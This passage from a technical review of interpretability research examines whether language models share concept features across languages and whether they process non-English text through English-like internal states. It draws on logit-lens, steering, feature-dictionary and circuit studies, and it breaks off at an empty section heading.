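On the two prompts that they analysed fully, the effect of ablating a feature had a correlation of about 0.81 with its attribution and about 0.12 with its activity. One of the prompts required the model to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. The feature for his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, was among the five most influential but ranked 70th by activity.

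The other prompt quotes a man named John, who wants to be alone, and ends with "John feels". The two features that contributed most to the answer "sad" respond to a wish for solitude and to sadness. The solitude feature was also the most active, excluding those that respond to the start of a text. The next two most active features respond to "be" in "want to be" and to the word "alone". On this prompt, the features that contributed most to the answer were more abstract than the other highly active ones.

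The overlap score used to compare Haiku with the smaller model counts every active feature equally, however little it affects the output. If influential features tend to be more abstract than the rest, as in the John example, the score will understate how much of the computation that most affects the output is shared across languages. But two prompts are weak evidence, and Templeton and colleagues describe the basketball example as somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the influential features mostly reflected the words of the input or the output.

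### The one-layer model

The argument also depends on a comparison with the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues examined in 2023. Templeton and colleagues later wrote that its features "reflected a very shallow knowledge of the world" and that they expected a much larger model to have deeper ones.

Many of the small model's features respond to surface properties of the text. The most thoroughly studied one responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is highly active. The feature also responds to Farsi and Urdu, which use the same script, so it spans several languages without representing the meaning of the text. Other features respond to Hebrew script, DNA sequences or base64, a format that encodes data as letters and digits.

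Many more features predict the next word. One is active on "the" in mathematical text and makes words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. Another predicts the "19" in "COVID-19". One of the larger dictionaries contained over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context.

The two studies can be compared most directly on subjects that both cover. The one-layer model has a feature for Canada, which predicts Canadian places where the grammar calls for a place name. Sonnet also has a Canada feature, and many of its country features are active on descriptions of the country as well as its name. The one-layer model's features for people typically respond to a name and predict the words that follow, while Sonnet's features for Margaret Thatcher or Albert Einstein are active on descriptions of the person and on the relevant history. This looks like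 a move from predicting words towards representing subjects.

But size is one of many differences between the models.

| | One-layer model | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | One layer | Many layers, number not disclosed |
| Activity that the dictionary rebuilds | Neurons of the only feedforward block | Residual stream at the middle layer |
| Training data | 100 billion tokens from a public text collection | Not disclosed, includes images |
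| Dictionary size | 512 to 131,072 features | About 1 to 34 million features |
| Features studied closely | Chosen because they are easy to define exactly | Partly chosen as signs of deeper understanding |

Depth alone could produce much of the contrast. In a one-layer model, the feedforward block's output goes almost directly to the scores for the next token. Bricken and colleagues point out that one can therefore read every feature as an action that makes some tokens more likely and others less. No later layer can use a feature for Canada in any other way. In Haiku, sharing is highest in the middle layers, which a one-layer model doesn't have. A deep model with few parameters might have abstract features in its middle layers that a one-layer model with many parameters would lack.

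The training data matter too. A model trained without images cannot have features for them, and one trained on very little Arabic would have had little opportunity to connect Arabic words with English ones, whatever its size.

The researchers also selected features in ways that exaggerate the contrast. Bricken and colleagues chose scripts and formats for detailed study because a simple rule can identify, for example, Arabic characters, which makes a feature's accuracy easy to measure. They note that other features in the same model respond to text about fantasy games, which would be much harder to define. Templeton and colleagues looked for sophisticated features, often by keeping only those active on every prompt in a varied set, which favours general features.

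The effect of dictionary size is harder to predict. Larger dictionaries tend to show more feature splitting. Sonnet's smallest dictionary has one feature for San Francisco, the middle one has two and the largest has eleven. In the one-layer model, a single base64 feature became three when the dictionary grew from 512 to 4,096 features. One of the three responds specifically to base64 that encodes ordinary text, a surprisingly subtle distinction for such a small model.

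On this evidence, Sonnet's much larger dictionaries should have made its features look narrower, which would strengthen the contrast, but Sonnet also has far more concepts to cover. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept tends to get its own feature once its frequency in the training data reaches slightly less than one in N tokens, where N is the number of active features in the dictionary. With a million active features, that is about once in a million tokens. A broad category, such as errors in code, comes up more often than any one kind of error, so a dictionary that is small for its model will tend to capture the category but not the specific kinds. Both of the abstract code features come from the smallest of the three dictionaries.

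Between these two studies, Anthropic also applied the method to an eight-layer model and reported interesting features. But the Sonnet study does not score the three models on a common measure of abstraction, so the results do not establish a trend. Comparing models of different sizes within one family, with similar data and tools for each, would remove most of these differences.

### Eyes and smiles in text

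In an informal update from October 2025, Anthropic studied drawings made of text, which fall between prose and pictures. The researchers had Claude draw smiley faces in keyboard characters and in SVG code, and removed any comments that might identify the face or its parts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a more recent model than Claude 3 Sonnet, the eye feature described earlier was still active on the characters and shapes that stand for eyes.

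Without labels, the model must rely on how the symbols are arranged. A single "@" does not activate the feature, but two do when they follow an underscore and a pair of slashes that resemble the top of a head. In SVG, a small circle activates the feature only after a larger circle for the face. When the researchers moved the code for the eyes above the rest of the drawing's code, the feature no longer activated there, because the model processes text in order and had not yet reached the face. As with the addition function, whether the same symbols activate the feature depends on what they represent in context.

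The researchers then gave a more complicated drawing of a dog to a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had not yet been trained as an assistant. Features for eyes, mouth and nose were active on the corresponding parts of the dog and on the face made of keyboard characters. When the researchers moved the curves that form the mouth away from the eyes, the mouth feature responded most strongly to the dog's rounded red collar. In a dog drawn by a person, no nose feature was active until the researchers moved the code for the nose below the code for the eyes.

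Mistakes such as confusing a collar with a mouth suggest that the features depend on a plausible reading of the drawing, since a feature that matched a fixed piece of code would not make them. The mistakes also show that this reading still depends on colour, shape and the order of the lines. Anthropic describes the features in one place as sensitive to details such as the colour of the circles and in another as quite resilient to changes in colour, but gives no figures that would settle how much such details matter.

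Anthropic also found such features in Haiku 3.5, but it reported the dog only for Sonnet 4.5. Without results for the same drawings from both models, we can't tell whether the more capable model recognizes things the lighter one misses.

The steering results show that some features active on prose also affect the pictures the model draws. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the code for a smiling face and asked for a similar picture. They looked for features to steer among those active on ordinary sentences about a concept. Steering negatively with a "say smile" feature, which makes the word "smile" more likely, gave the new face a frown, and did the same to the face made of keyboard characters. Steering about halfway between the smile and the frown produced a straight mouth. Steering with a "say cat" feature added ears, whiskers and a muzzle.

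Features that promote a word worked better for this than features that respond to the concept in the input. A model may therefore use one feature to recognize a smile and another to draw one, and each may be shared between prose and pictures. The swaps in Haiku involved a similar division between features for the idea of small size and features for saying "large".

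## The case that large models work through English

A feature that activates on both French and Chinese prompts may represent an idea that isn't tied to any language. It may also be something the model learned mostly from English, and activate because the model first converts French and Chinese text into English-like internal states. The cross-language features in Haiku and Sonnet fit either explanation.

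The second description is the English pivot hypothesis. In its strongest form, it holds that text in other languages reaches the middle layers in a form close to its English equivalent, that the model does most of its processing of meaning there, and that the last layers convert the result into the language of the answer. The model need not write out a hidden English translation for this to be true. A model could develop this way because of its training data. If nine-tenths of the text is English, most of what the model learned came from English, and mapping French onto English is easier than learning everything again in French.

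### Prompts with one right answer

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, looked for such a pivot in Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta. They tested all three sizes, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and 32, 40 and 80 layers respectively. English makes up 89.7% of the training data. Chinese makes up 0.13%, which is still 2.6 billion tokens.

Telling which language an internal state is closest to requires prompts whose next word is obvious and belongs to only one language. A token like "an" would be useless, since it occurs in English, French and German. The experiments used three tasks. In the translation task, the prompt gives four words with their translations and then a fifth word without one, such as French "fleur" followed by an opening quotation mark where the Chinese word for "flower" should go. In the repetition task, the model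 copies a word in the same language. In the cloze task, the model fills in the missing word in a sentence, such as one describing something that people often give as a gift and that grows in gardens.

The Chinese words were all single tokens with single-token English translations. The researchers also tested German, French and Russian, excluding any word that starts with the same token as its English translation. This left 56 to 139 words per language.

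They then applied the logit lens to the state at the last token of the prompt, after every layer:

$$P_j(t) \propto e^{\,u_t \cdot h_j}$$

Here *hⱼ* is the internal state after layer *j*, and *uₜ* is the vector that the model's final step uses to score token *t*. The researchers compared the probability of the English word "flower" with that of its Chinese translation. In French-to-Chinese translation, English is neither the source nor the target language, so a high probability for "flower" must come from the model itself.

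### English first, then Chinese

In the translation and cloze tasks, neither the English word nor the Chinese word has any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle layer, the English word's probability rises sharply and then declines. The Chinese word's probability grows slowly, overtakes the English word's and climbs steeply over the last five layers. This happens at all three model sizes, and the order is the same for German, French and Russian.

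The one exception is repeating a Chinese word, where the probability of Chinese rises at the same time as that of English or faster. This may be because copying requires less understanding than translating, and because all the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German ones and 13% of the Russian ones. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is less pronounced when the model has a token for the whole word.

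They also tested the 7-billion-parameter model on Estonian. Translation into Estonian showed the usual pattern. The cloze task was too hard for the model, which never gave the right answer, but the right answer had a slightly higher probability in the middle layers, where the lens mostly shows English words. This is consistent with the model sometimes finding the answer in an English-like form and then failing to turn it into Estonian, but the effect is too small to be strong evidence.

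For translation into Chinese by the largest model, the researchers divided the layers into three phases.

| Layers | Entropy of the lens reading | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to about 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how widely the lens spreads probability over possible next tokens. The maximum for Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens is about 15 bits, so at 14 bits the lens reveals almost nothing. An entropy of 1–2 bits is equivalent to a choice among two to four equally likely tokens.

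Token energy measures how much of a state bears on the next word at all. It is the square root of

$$E^2 = \frac{\text{average of } \cos^2(h, u_t) \text{ over all tokens } t}{\text{average of } \cos^2(u_s, u_t) \text{ over all pairs of tokens } s, t}$$

The numerator is large if the state *h* points in the same directions as the token vectors. The denominator is the typical value for the token vectors themselves, so a state that resembles them as much as they resemble one another would score 100%.

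### Concepts that lie closer to English

The low energy in the second phase is the main reason Wendler and colleagues do not conclude that Llama-2 translates everything into English. If the model had translated "fleur" into "flower" and continued from there, the state should look much like the vector for "flower". Instead, most of the state points in directions that hardly affect the next word, and the logit lens cannot show what is stored in them.

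The researchers therefore propose that the middle layers represent concepts. A state for the concept of a flower also holds information about the context and the language of the answer. It lies near the words for the concept in any language, but nearest to the English word because the model saw so much English in training. The last phase discards what is no longer needed and moves the state to the right word in the right language. On this account, English is a pivot in the sense that concepts lie closer to English words, and the model doesn't need to pass through those words themselves.

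This reading is weaker than the popular idea that a model "thinks in English", but it still matters whether the model's concepts are biased towards English. The authors worry that such a bias could affect the model's behaviour, for example where a language uses one word for two ideas that English separates. They leave that for future work, and their experiments, which mostly use common nouns, would not reveal it.

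### Nouns and verbs, but seldom "the"

Single-word tests are simplified, since models usually write whole sentences. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, had four open models write 720 sentences each and checked every generated word. They counted a word as routed through English if the logit lens decoded an English equivalent. GPT-4o judged whether two words were equivalent, and the researchers checked 100 of its judgements by hand.

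When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat sailing smoothly, the words for "water", "lake" and "sun" first appeared in its internal states in English, while "du" and "le" did not. More generally, nouns and verbs often passed through English, while prepositions and articles seldom did in the two models that used English least. In a Dutch sentence about people growing their own food, "growing" appeared in the internal states several tokens before the model wrote the Dutch verb, which suggests the model may have planned the word in English.

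The method has some weaknesses. When a word is the same in both languages, as "water" is in English and Dutch, no one can tell whether the model went through English, so the researchers reported these cases separately. Grammatical words may also behave differently in other settings. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) found that when a model translated from English into Norwegian, the total probability of English grammatical words rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. These prompts started from English, unlike the French and Dutch ones, which could explain some of the difference.

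Schut and colleagues found large differences between the models:

| Model | Main training languages | Mandarin words routed through English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% |

They then steered the models to test whether the English-like states affect the output. To make a model write about a topic, they computed the difference between its internal states on sentences that contain the topic word and sentences that don't, and added this difference to its states as it wrote. They added a second difference to push the model towards the desired language. They repeated this for 72 words and counted a success when the word appeared in a coherent sentence.

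Topic differences computed from English sentences generally worked best, even compared with those computed from sentences in the output language. Schut and colleagues argue that if concepts were equally distant from all languages, every language should have worked about as well.

This is the best evidence for the strong form of the view, but it has another possible explanation. The models have seen far more English, and English words take fewer tokens (1.4 on average in Llama-3.1-70B, against about 2.1 for German). The advantage of English could therefore come from its sentences giving a more precise estimate of a direction that isn't specific to any language.

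Another experiment in the same study fits the idea of neutral concepts at least as well. The researchers supposed that the state for a fact is the sum of a part for the fact and a part for the language:

$$h(\text{capital of Canada}) = h_{\text{Ottawa}} + h_{\text{English}}$$
$$h(\text{hoofdstad van Canada}) = h_{\text{Ottawa}} + h_{\text{Dutch}}$$

If this is right, a blend of the two states should still contain "Ottawa" in full and mix only the languages. The results roughly matched this prediction, as accuracy stayed between the levels for the two languages and only the language of the answer changed. But the models tended to answer in English, so English seems to be at least the default.

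### Code, arithmetic, pictures and sound

A model trained mostly on English text could rely on English more than on other languages. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose that a model's middle layers place inputs with similar meanings near one another, even when the inputs are of different kinds. They also propose that this shared space, or "hub", is easiest to read in the model's dominant language. The name comes from a theory that one region of the human brain combines information from the senses.

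One study tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. In each model, a sentence and its translation had more similar internal states than two unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers. When Llama-3 processed Chinese text from Wikipedia, its states were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word itself from layer 17 to layer 31, near the end of the model.

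Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, processed English through states closer to Chinese. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) reports that the middle layers of LLM-jp, which was trained on a large share of Japanese data, are mainly Japanese. The pivot seems to depend on the dominant language of the training data, which is most often English. In BLOOM, whose training languages are more balanced, translations still had similar representations in the middle layers, but no language stood out.

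Wu and colleagues then tested arithmetic, code, images and sound. The state for "5+3" was closer to the state for "two plus six" than to the state for an expression with a different value. When Llama-2 processed a Python list, the lens often gave "and" at the commas, as if the model were reading out the list in English. Just before the model filled in a function argument, its state was closer to the argument's role, such as "start" or "end", than to the value that came next. In models that take images or sound, an image's state was closer to its own caption than to another caption, and a recording's state was closer to its own label than to another label.

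Some of these effects are modest. For numbers, the English word and the numeral were about equally likely until layer 25. When LLaVA, an image model, processed a patch of plain colour, the name of the colour was the closest token in at most a little over 20% of cases, though that is far above chance for a vocabulary of thousands of tokens.

The interventions are more persuasive, since they use English to change how a model handles something that is not English.

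| Input | Change made with English words | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, such as 4=1+3 | Move the state after "+" from "three" towards "two" | Over 90% of cases gave the lower number and then corrected the sum, as in 4=1+2+1 |
| Python call, range(end) | Add "start" and subtract "end" | 67% of 159 calls became range(0, end) |
| Picture with two colours | Replace the states for one colour with those of another colour's name | Over 80% of 48 pictures, with the other colour still named correctly |
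| Recording of an animal | Move the state from the animal's name to an animal that isn't a mammal | The model became less likely to call it a mammal |

The arithmetic result is the strongest evidence here. An intervention that only made the token "2" more likely would not have led the model to add "+1" afterwards. The sum came out right, so the changed state must have altered the later steps of the calculation too. Similarly, in the picture test, an intervention that simply made the model say "red" would have spoiled its answer about the other colour. Still, these are the best figures across a range of strengths or layers, and the image model could recognize only four colours reliably.

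Wu and colleagues also steered Llama-3 towards positive or negative continuations of Spanish and Chinese text. Steering with the difference between "Good" and "Bad" in English worked about as well as using the same pair in the language of the text. Schut and colleagues found that English worked better, so the two results differ on whether English has an advantage or only does as well as the text's own language.

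### Does the English phase grow with size?

In Llama-2, the English phase persists from 7 to 70 billion parameters but does not clearly strengthen. At each size, English rises around the middle layer and gives way near the end. The phase covers more layers in the 70-billion model, mostly because that model is deeper. It lasts 30 layers there, while the entire 7-billion model has 32. Wu and colleagues also found very similar trends at 70 billion parameters and at 7 or 8 billion.

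Two other studies suggest that the English phase shrinks as models grow. Schut and colleagues propose that smaller models route more words through English because they have less room for separate representations. Their four models are poor evidence for this. Aya-23-35B used English least, although it is half the size of Llama-3.1-70B. Mixtral-8x22B, which they count as a smaller model, uses only some of its parameters on each token but has more in total than Llama. The number of main training languages correctly ranks the four models by English use, while their size does not. Schut and colleagues object that the number of languages can't fully explain the gap between Mixtral and Llama, since French and German are main languages for both.

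In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) provide a better comparison by testing three sizes each of two model families, Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (3, 7 and 32 billion). They gave the models multiple-choice questions in many languages and used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of answers in the question's language with those of their English translations.

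In Gemma 2B and 9B and Qwen 3B, English was ahead in the middle layers. In Gemma 27B, the language of the question was ahead from layer 22 onward, and Qwen 7B and 32B showed a similar trend. The change happens between 9 and 27 billion parameters in Gemma and between 3 and 7 billion in Qwen, so parameter count alone doesn't determine which language leads.

Another problem is that the prompts list the possible answers in the language of the question, so a model can raise the probability of those answers by copying. In Llama-2, the probability of the input language rose earliest on the copying task. If larger models are better at keeping track of the listed answers, the lens would show less English in them even if they handled meaning in the same way as smaller models. Wendler and colleagues used translation and cloze prompts that do not contain the answer, which may be why they found no such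 change.

The results that don't depend on the lens are harder to dismiss. Lim and colleagues found that larger models answered more questions correctly but gained little consistency across languages relative to their size and accuracy. Steering the models towards English-like states improved the results of smaller models, while steering them away from those states made their answers diverge. They conclude that large models have enough capacity to store and retrieve knowledge separately in each language. This contradicts the claim that larger models share more, if shared features should lead to the same answers.

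The contradiction is weaker for the lens results. Suppose that a state is the sum of a concept part *c* and a language part *l*, as in the example of Ottawa. The lens then measures the lead of the English word over the native one as

$$\log\frac{P(\text{English})}{P(\text{native})} = (u_{\text{English}} - u_{\text{native}})\cdot c \;+\; (u_{\text{English}} - u_{\text{native}})\cdot l$$

If a larger model represents the language of the answer more strongly or earlier, the second term becomes more negative and English's lead shrinks, while the concept part stays the same. A model could therefore share more of its concepts across languages and look less English through the lens.

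How much English appears also depends on the lens. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, found more English with the plain logit lens than with either the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer, or a method that compares a state to typical states for each language. Wendler and colleagues had avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to reproduce the model's final output, which would hide any earlier English stage. Even with the plain lens, Bayazit and colleagues found English a stronger competitor in Llama-2-7B than in Aya-23-8B, and weaker still in Apertus-8B, a more multilingual model. The three models are about the same size, so size cannot explain the difference.

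### Sharing more and still leaning on English

The overlap score for Haiku measures how many features languages share, not which language the model organizes them around. If a larger model were better at converting French into English-like states, a French paragraph would activate more of the same features as its English translation, and the score would rise. The score for French and Chinese would also rise, because both would activate the same English-like features. The higher overlap in Haiku is therefore what one would see if larger models were better at using English as a pivot.

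The swaps in Haiku have the same limitation. The inserted features came from English prompts, so the swaps' success doesn't show whether the shared machinery favours English. Distinguishing a language-neutral space from an English one requires other tests, such as checking whether features from Chinese work as well in English as features from English work in Chinese.

The difference would matter in practice if agreement between languages depended on English. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports evidence of this in the visible reasoning of AI agents that use software tools. When the tasks were in Indian languages such as Hindi and Tamil, about 99% of the characters in the agents' reasoning were plain Latin characters, because the agents translated the tasks into English and planned in English. Instructions to reason in the language of the task almost never worked. In the three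 models that relied most on English, removing the English step made the agents' actions agree less across languages, after the researchers controlled for the length of the reasoning. This shows that a model can behave consistently across languages because it handles them all in English, but the evidence comes from written reasoning, so it doesn't show that the model's middle layers also work through English.

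## The case that small models already share

Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more features across languages than a smaller Anthropic model does, which suggests that small models represent languages more separately. An older argument predicts the reverse, because a model with few parameters has less room to store the same idea several times and so benefits more from using one feature for every language. On this view, sharing comes from limited capacity and long training, and small models should already share many features.

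### Why a shortage of parameters might help

A model that represents 10,000 concepts in five languages needs 50,000 features if each language has its own. If the languages share features, it needs 10,000, plus whatever it takes to track the language of the text and turn each concept into a word. Superposition provides some extra room, but packing in more features increases interference, so using fewer still helps. Researchers call this explanation for sharing the compression hypothesis.

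The hypothesis clearly predicts more sharing in the smaller of two models only if both learn from the same data. A model is short of parameters only relative to what it has to learn, and developers usually train larger models on more text. A large commercial model could therefore be just as short of parameters as a small research model.

### English and a copy of English

*Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality* (Dufter and Schütze, 2020) makes such a comparison. BERT is a model that fills in hidden words in a sentence instead of predicting the next one. Its multilingual version learned from the 104 largest language editions of Wikipedia with no information about which words or texts correspond across languages, yet it can often apply what it learns in one language to another.

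To find out why, they studied a smaller version of the problem. Their text was the New Testament in simple English, about 17,000 sentences. They made a second language, "Fake-English", by giving every token a copy with a different ID number. The two languages have the same grammar but no tokens in common, so a model can connect a token with its copy only through the contexts in which they appear.

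They trained a small model with fewer than a million parameters and a much larger one with the same number of layers, whose internal state was twelve times as long. Their score for sharing is

$$\mu = \tfrac{1}{4}(\tau_0 + \tau_8 + \rho_0 + \rho_8)$$

Here *τ* is the proportion of words whose nearest neighbour in the other language is the correct translation, *ρ* is the same proportion for whole sentences, and the subscripts give the layer. A score of 1 means the model matches every word or sentence correctly.

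Ordinary BERT training links the two languages in three ways. They share the codes for a word's position in the sentence, and they share special tokens, such as the one that marks a hidden word. Training also replaces some words with random ones, which can come from either language. The researchers removed these links and measured the effect on both models.

| Training setup | Small model | Large model |
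|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Separate position codes for each language | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Separate position codes and special tokens, no random words | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The small model shares more in every row, as the compression hypothesis predicts. The gap in the top row is not clear-cut, because the large model was worse at matching words but as good or better at matching sentences. The results without position codes are stronger evidence, because the large model lost almost all its sharing while the small model kept some. The large model apparently had enough capacity to treat the languages separately and did so once they had less in common.

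But the large model was far too big for its data. It nearly memorized the training text and predicted unfamiliar text worse than the small model did. Most of its sharing appeared only after it began to overfit. Dufter and Schütze acknowledge that it would be difficult to build a model with this much excess capacity for 104 Wikipedias, and suggest that multilingual BERT may have too few parameters. They also couldn't repeat the size comparison on real languages. They used only the larger design for English, German and Hindi because the small one performed poorly on that much text.

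A shortage of parameters was not enough by itself, either, because a model can save room by merging two languages only if it can learn how they correspond. When the researchers reversed the word order of every Fake-English sentence, the small model's score fell from 0.70 to 0.01. When they trained it on half the text in English and the other half in Fake-English, so that no sentence appeared in both, it scored 0.25.

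### Neurons that merge during training

If compression causes sharing, a model should begin with separate representations and merge them as it runs short of capacity. Dufter and Schütze did see sharing rise late in training. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, looked for the same sequence in models trained on ordinary text. They used the BLOOM models with 560 million and 7.1 billion parameters, because BLOOM's developers released copies saved during training. They also trained their own 257-million-parameter model on 16 languages.

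They studied single neurons rather than features from a dictionary. For 200 concepts, such as "earthquake" and "joy", they collected English sentences that contain the concept and others that do not, and had a translation model translate them all. They then scored each neuron by how well its activity separated the two groups, and kept the 500 best neurons for each concept in each language. Their measure of sharing was

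$$O = \frac{|S_1 \cap S_2|}{500}$$

where *S₁* and *S₂* are the sets of neurons for one concept in two languages.

By the end of training, two languages shared on average about a sixth of these neurons in the 560-million-parameter model. Two random selections of 500 would share far fewer, since the model has many thousands of neurons. A sixth would be about 0.09 on the overlap score used for Haiku, but it isn't comparable with Haiku's figures, which cover all the features active on a paragraph rather than a fixed number of neurons for one concept.

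Most of the shared neurons were in layers 10 to 17 of 24. Alignment between languages grew strongly over the first 100,000 training steps and hardly changed over the remaining 300,000.

In a separate test that supports the same conclusion, the researchers trained a simple classifier to guess the language of a text from the model's internal state at each layer. When the model had trained for 1,000 steps, the classifier did well at every layer. By 400,000 steps, its accuracy at the first layer had dropped to 57%. Accuracy recovered in the next layers, fell again towards layer 14, and rose in the last layers. The model seems to discard some information about which language a text is in at the layers where its concept neurons overlap most.

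They also checked whether the neurons affect the output. They held the 500 "earthquake" neurons found from Spanish text at their typical activity for that concept and had the model generate text from only a start marker. At step 10,000, it mostly wrote in Spanish about earthquakes. At step 400,000, the text was still related to the concept but mostly in English. So the neurons that best identify a concept in Spanish text no longer determined the language of the output, as expected if they now represent only the concept. English may be the model's default when the prompt doesn't indicate a language. Activating neurons found from Swahili text never produced a notable amount of Swahili.

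Riemenschneider and Frank show that separate representations merge during training, but they did not vary capacity to test whether a shortage of it causes the merging. The same trend appeared in all three models. The largest has almost 13 times as many parameters as the smaller BLOOM model, so either it also lacked capacity or something else causes the merging. One possible cause is training itself, since a model that sees more text has more chances to learn that two words play the same role.

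### One circuit for English and Chinese

*The Same but Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) examines how BLOOM-560M performs a complete task: continuing sentences such as "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier researchers had worked out how GPT-2, an English model, does this. Some attention heads detect that "Susan" appears twice, others stop later heads from attending to that name, and a third group copies the remaining name. Researchers call such a set of cooperating parts a circuit.

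Zhang and colleagues translated the sentences into Chinese. The model preferred the correct name in all the English cases and 95% of the Chinese ones. The researchers then counted how often each attention head made a large contribution on 50 examples in each language. The correlation of these counts was 0.72 between the two languages, and 0.48 between the English version of this task and an unrelated English task, putting verbs into the past tense. So the heads the model used depended more on the task than on the language. They also used a form of activation patching to test what the important heads do, and found that most had the same function in both languages.

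The past-tense task shows a limit to this sharing. English marks the tense on the verb and Chinese does not. The model used largely the same attention heads for both languages, but it used its feedforward blocks to add the marking only in English. So even a model of this size has separate parts for what is specific to one language.

The compression hypothesis fits these results, but another experiment in the same study complicates it. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-2 with a separately trained Chinese model that has the same architecture. The two had largely similar circuits for the names task, with small differences, such as one type of head that appeared only in the Chinese model. Neither model had a second language, so neither needed to share circuits between languages to save room. The similarity must therefore come from the task, which seems to have one solution that training tends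 to reach.

This suggests another way sharing could arise, even in a model that isn't short of parameters. If English and Chinese each lead a model towards the same procedure, a bilingual model that has learned it for one language can use it for the other once the inputs line up. However, copying a name is an especially favourable case because it depends little on what the words mean, so the study is much weaker evidence about features for concepts than about attention heads and procedures.

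### Training on five languages from the beginning

Existing models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the data. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, by Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, avoids part of this problem because the researchers trained their own models, in two designs, on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. For each design, English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text, and the other four languages split the rest equally, so at 90% English each had only 2.5%.

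| | 12-layer models | 4-layer models |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | About 178 million | About 68 million |
| Training text | Web pages | Simple short stories, translated into all five languages |
| Amount of text | 3.55 billion tokens | 1.37 billion tokens |
| Longest text the model can read | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens |

They also trained a 12-layer model without English, on equal parts of the other four languages, and included Llama-3.2-1B, a finished model from Meta with about a billion parameters. All the models they trained themselves used one tokenizer, built from equal amounts of each language. Its vocabulary of 119,547 tokens is large for such small models. The token vectors take up more than half of the 12-layer model's parameters, so its total parameter count overstates the capacity of its layers.

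For each model they trained a cross-layer transcoder on equal amounts of text in each language. They then gave every feature a language-entropy score. If *Aₗ(f)* is the number of short text sequences in language *l* on which feature *f* is active, the score is

$$p_l(f) = \frac{A_l(f)}{\sum_{l'} A_{l'}(f)}, \qquad H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l} p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f)$$

Here *pₗ(f)* is the fraction of the feature's active sequences that are in language *l*. Dividing by log 5, the largest value the sum can take with five languages, keeps the score between 0 and 1. Four invented features, each active on 100 sequences, illustrate the score.

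| English | German | French | Arabic | Chinese | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 80 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 |

A feature that English and French share equally scores lower than a feature that is mainly English and occasionally active elsewhere, so middling scores are ambiguous. Even a score near 1 doesn't show that a feature represents a meaning, since a feature for commas would also be active in all five languages. The researchers calculated each feature's score from the 100 sequences on which it was most active, which reduces the influence of faint, accidental activity. They then weighted the scores by how often each feature is active and averaged them for each layer.

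At every proportion of English, the average score in the 12-layer models was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The model without English had the same curve, peaking in layers 5 and 6, so sharing features in the middle layers doesn't require English or any other dominant language. Llama-3.2-1B's score also rose in the middle but jumped again at the last layer, which the researchers suspect is an effect of how they trained the transcoder.

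A model of 178 million parameters is tiny by commercial standards, so this is good evidence that sharing doesn't require a large model. Attribution graphs for individual prompts agreed with the averages. When the models completed a list of seasons or days of the week, features in the middle layers responded to several languages. When they had to supply a preposition, as after "It was a piece", the features were mostly specific to one language.

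The averages can hide gaps. In Arabic, the 90% English model lacked a group of features that connects men with women, and it failed to give the opposite of "men". The group was present in the models with at most 50% English. When the researchers added the missing features to the Arabic prompt, at a strength they found by trying many values, the model answered correctly. A model that has seen little text in a language can therefore fail to connect that language to particular shared features, even if it has the usual shared middle overall.

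Harrasse and colleagues also report that about 77% of the features specific to a non-English language overlap with those specific to English in the 20% English models, and 84% in the 90% models. These figures are hard to interpret because they count a feature as specific to a language if at least half the sequences it is active on are in that language. Two languages can both meet that condition only if they split the sequences exactly evenly, so the overlap should be close to zero. The rise from 77% to 84% is therefore weak evidence that more English leads the other languages to share more features with it.

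### The four-layer exception

The 4-layer models did not show the pattern. Their scores were similar in all layers, and the researchers infer that a model must reach a minimum size before its middle layers share more features than its other layers. If so, very small models would be an exception to the view that small models already share features, and size would still matter among the smallest models.

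The comparison can't support that inference on its own. The 4-layer models have fewer parameters, but they also have a third as many layers and were trained on less text, which was much simpler. The researchers attribute the result to depth in their heading for it. Depth is a plausible cause because a model's first and last layers deal largely with the tokens of each language, which leaves a 4-layer model only two layers for anything else. A narrow model with twelve layers might have the pattern even if a wider one with four layers did not.

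A model whose features were highly multilingual in every layer would also have a flat curve, so a flat curve doesn't mean that there is little sharing. The 4-layer models predicted text well in all five languages, even when 90% of the training text was English, which would be surprising if they had learned each language separately from so little text. The exception shows that these models don't divide the work between layers in the usual way, but not whether they share less.

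### Grammar in an English-heavy model and a balanced one

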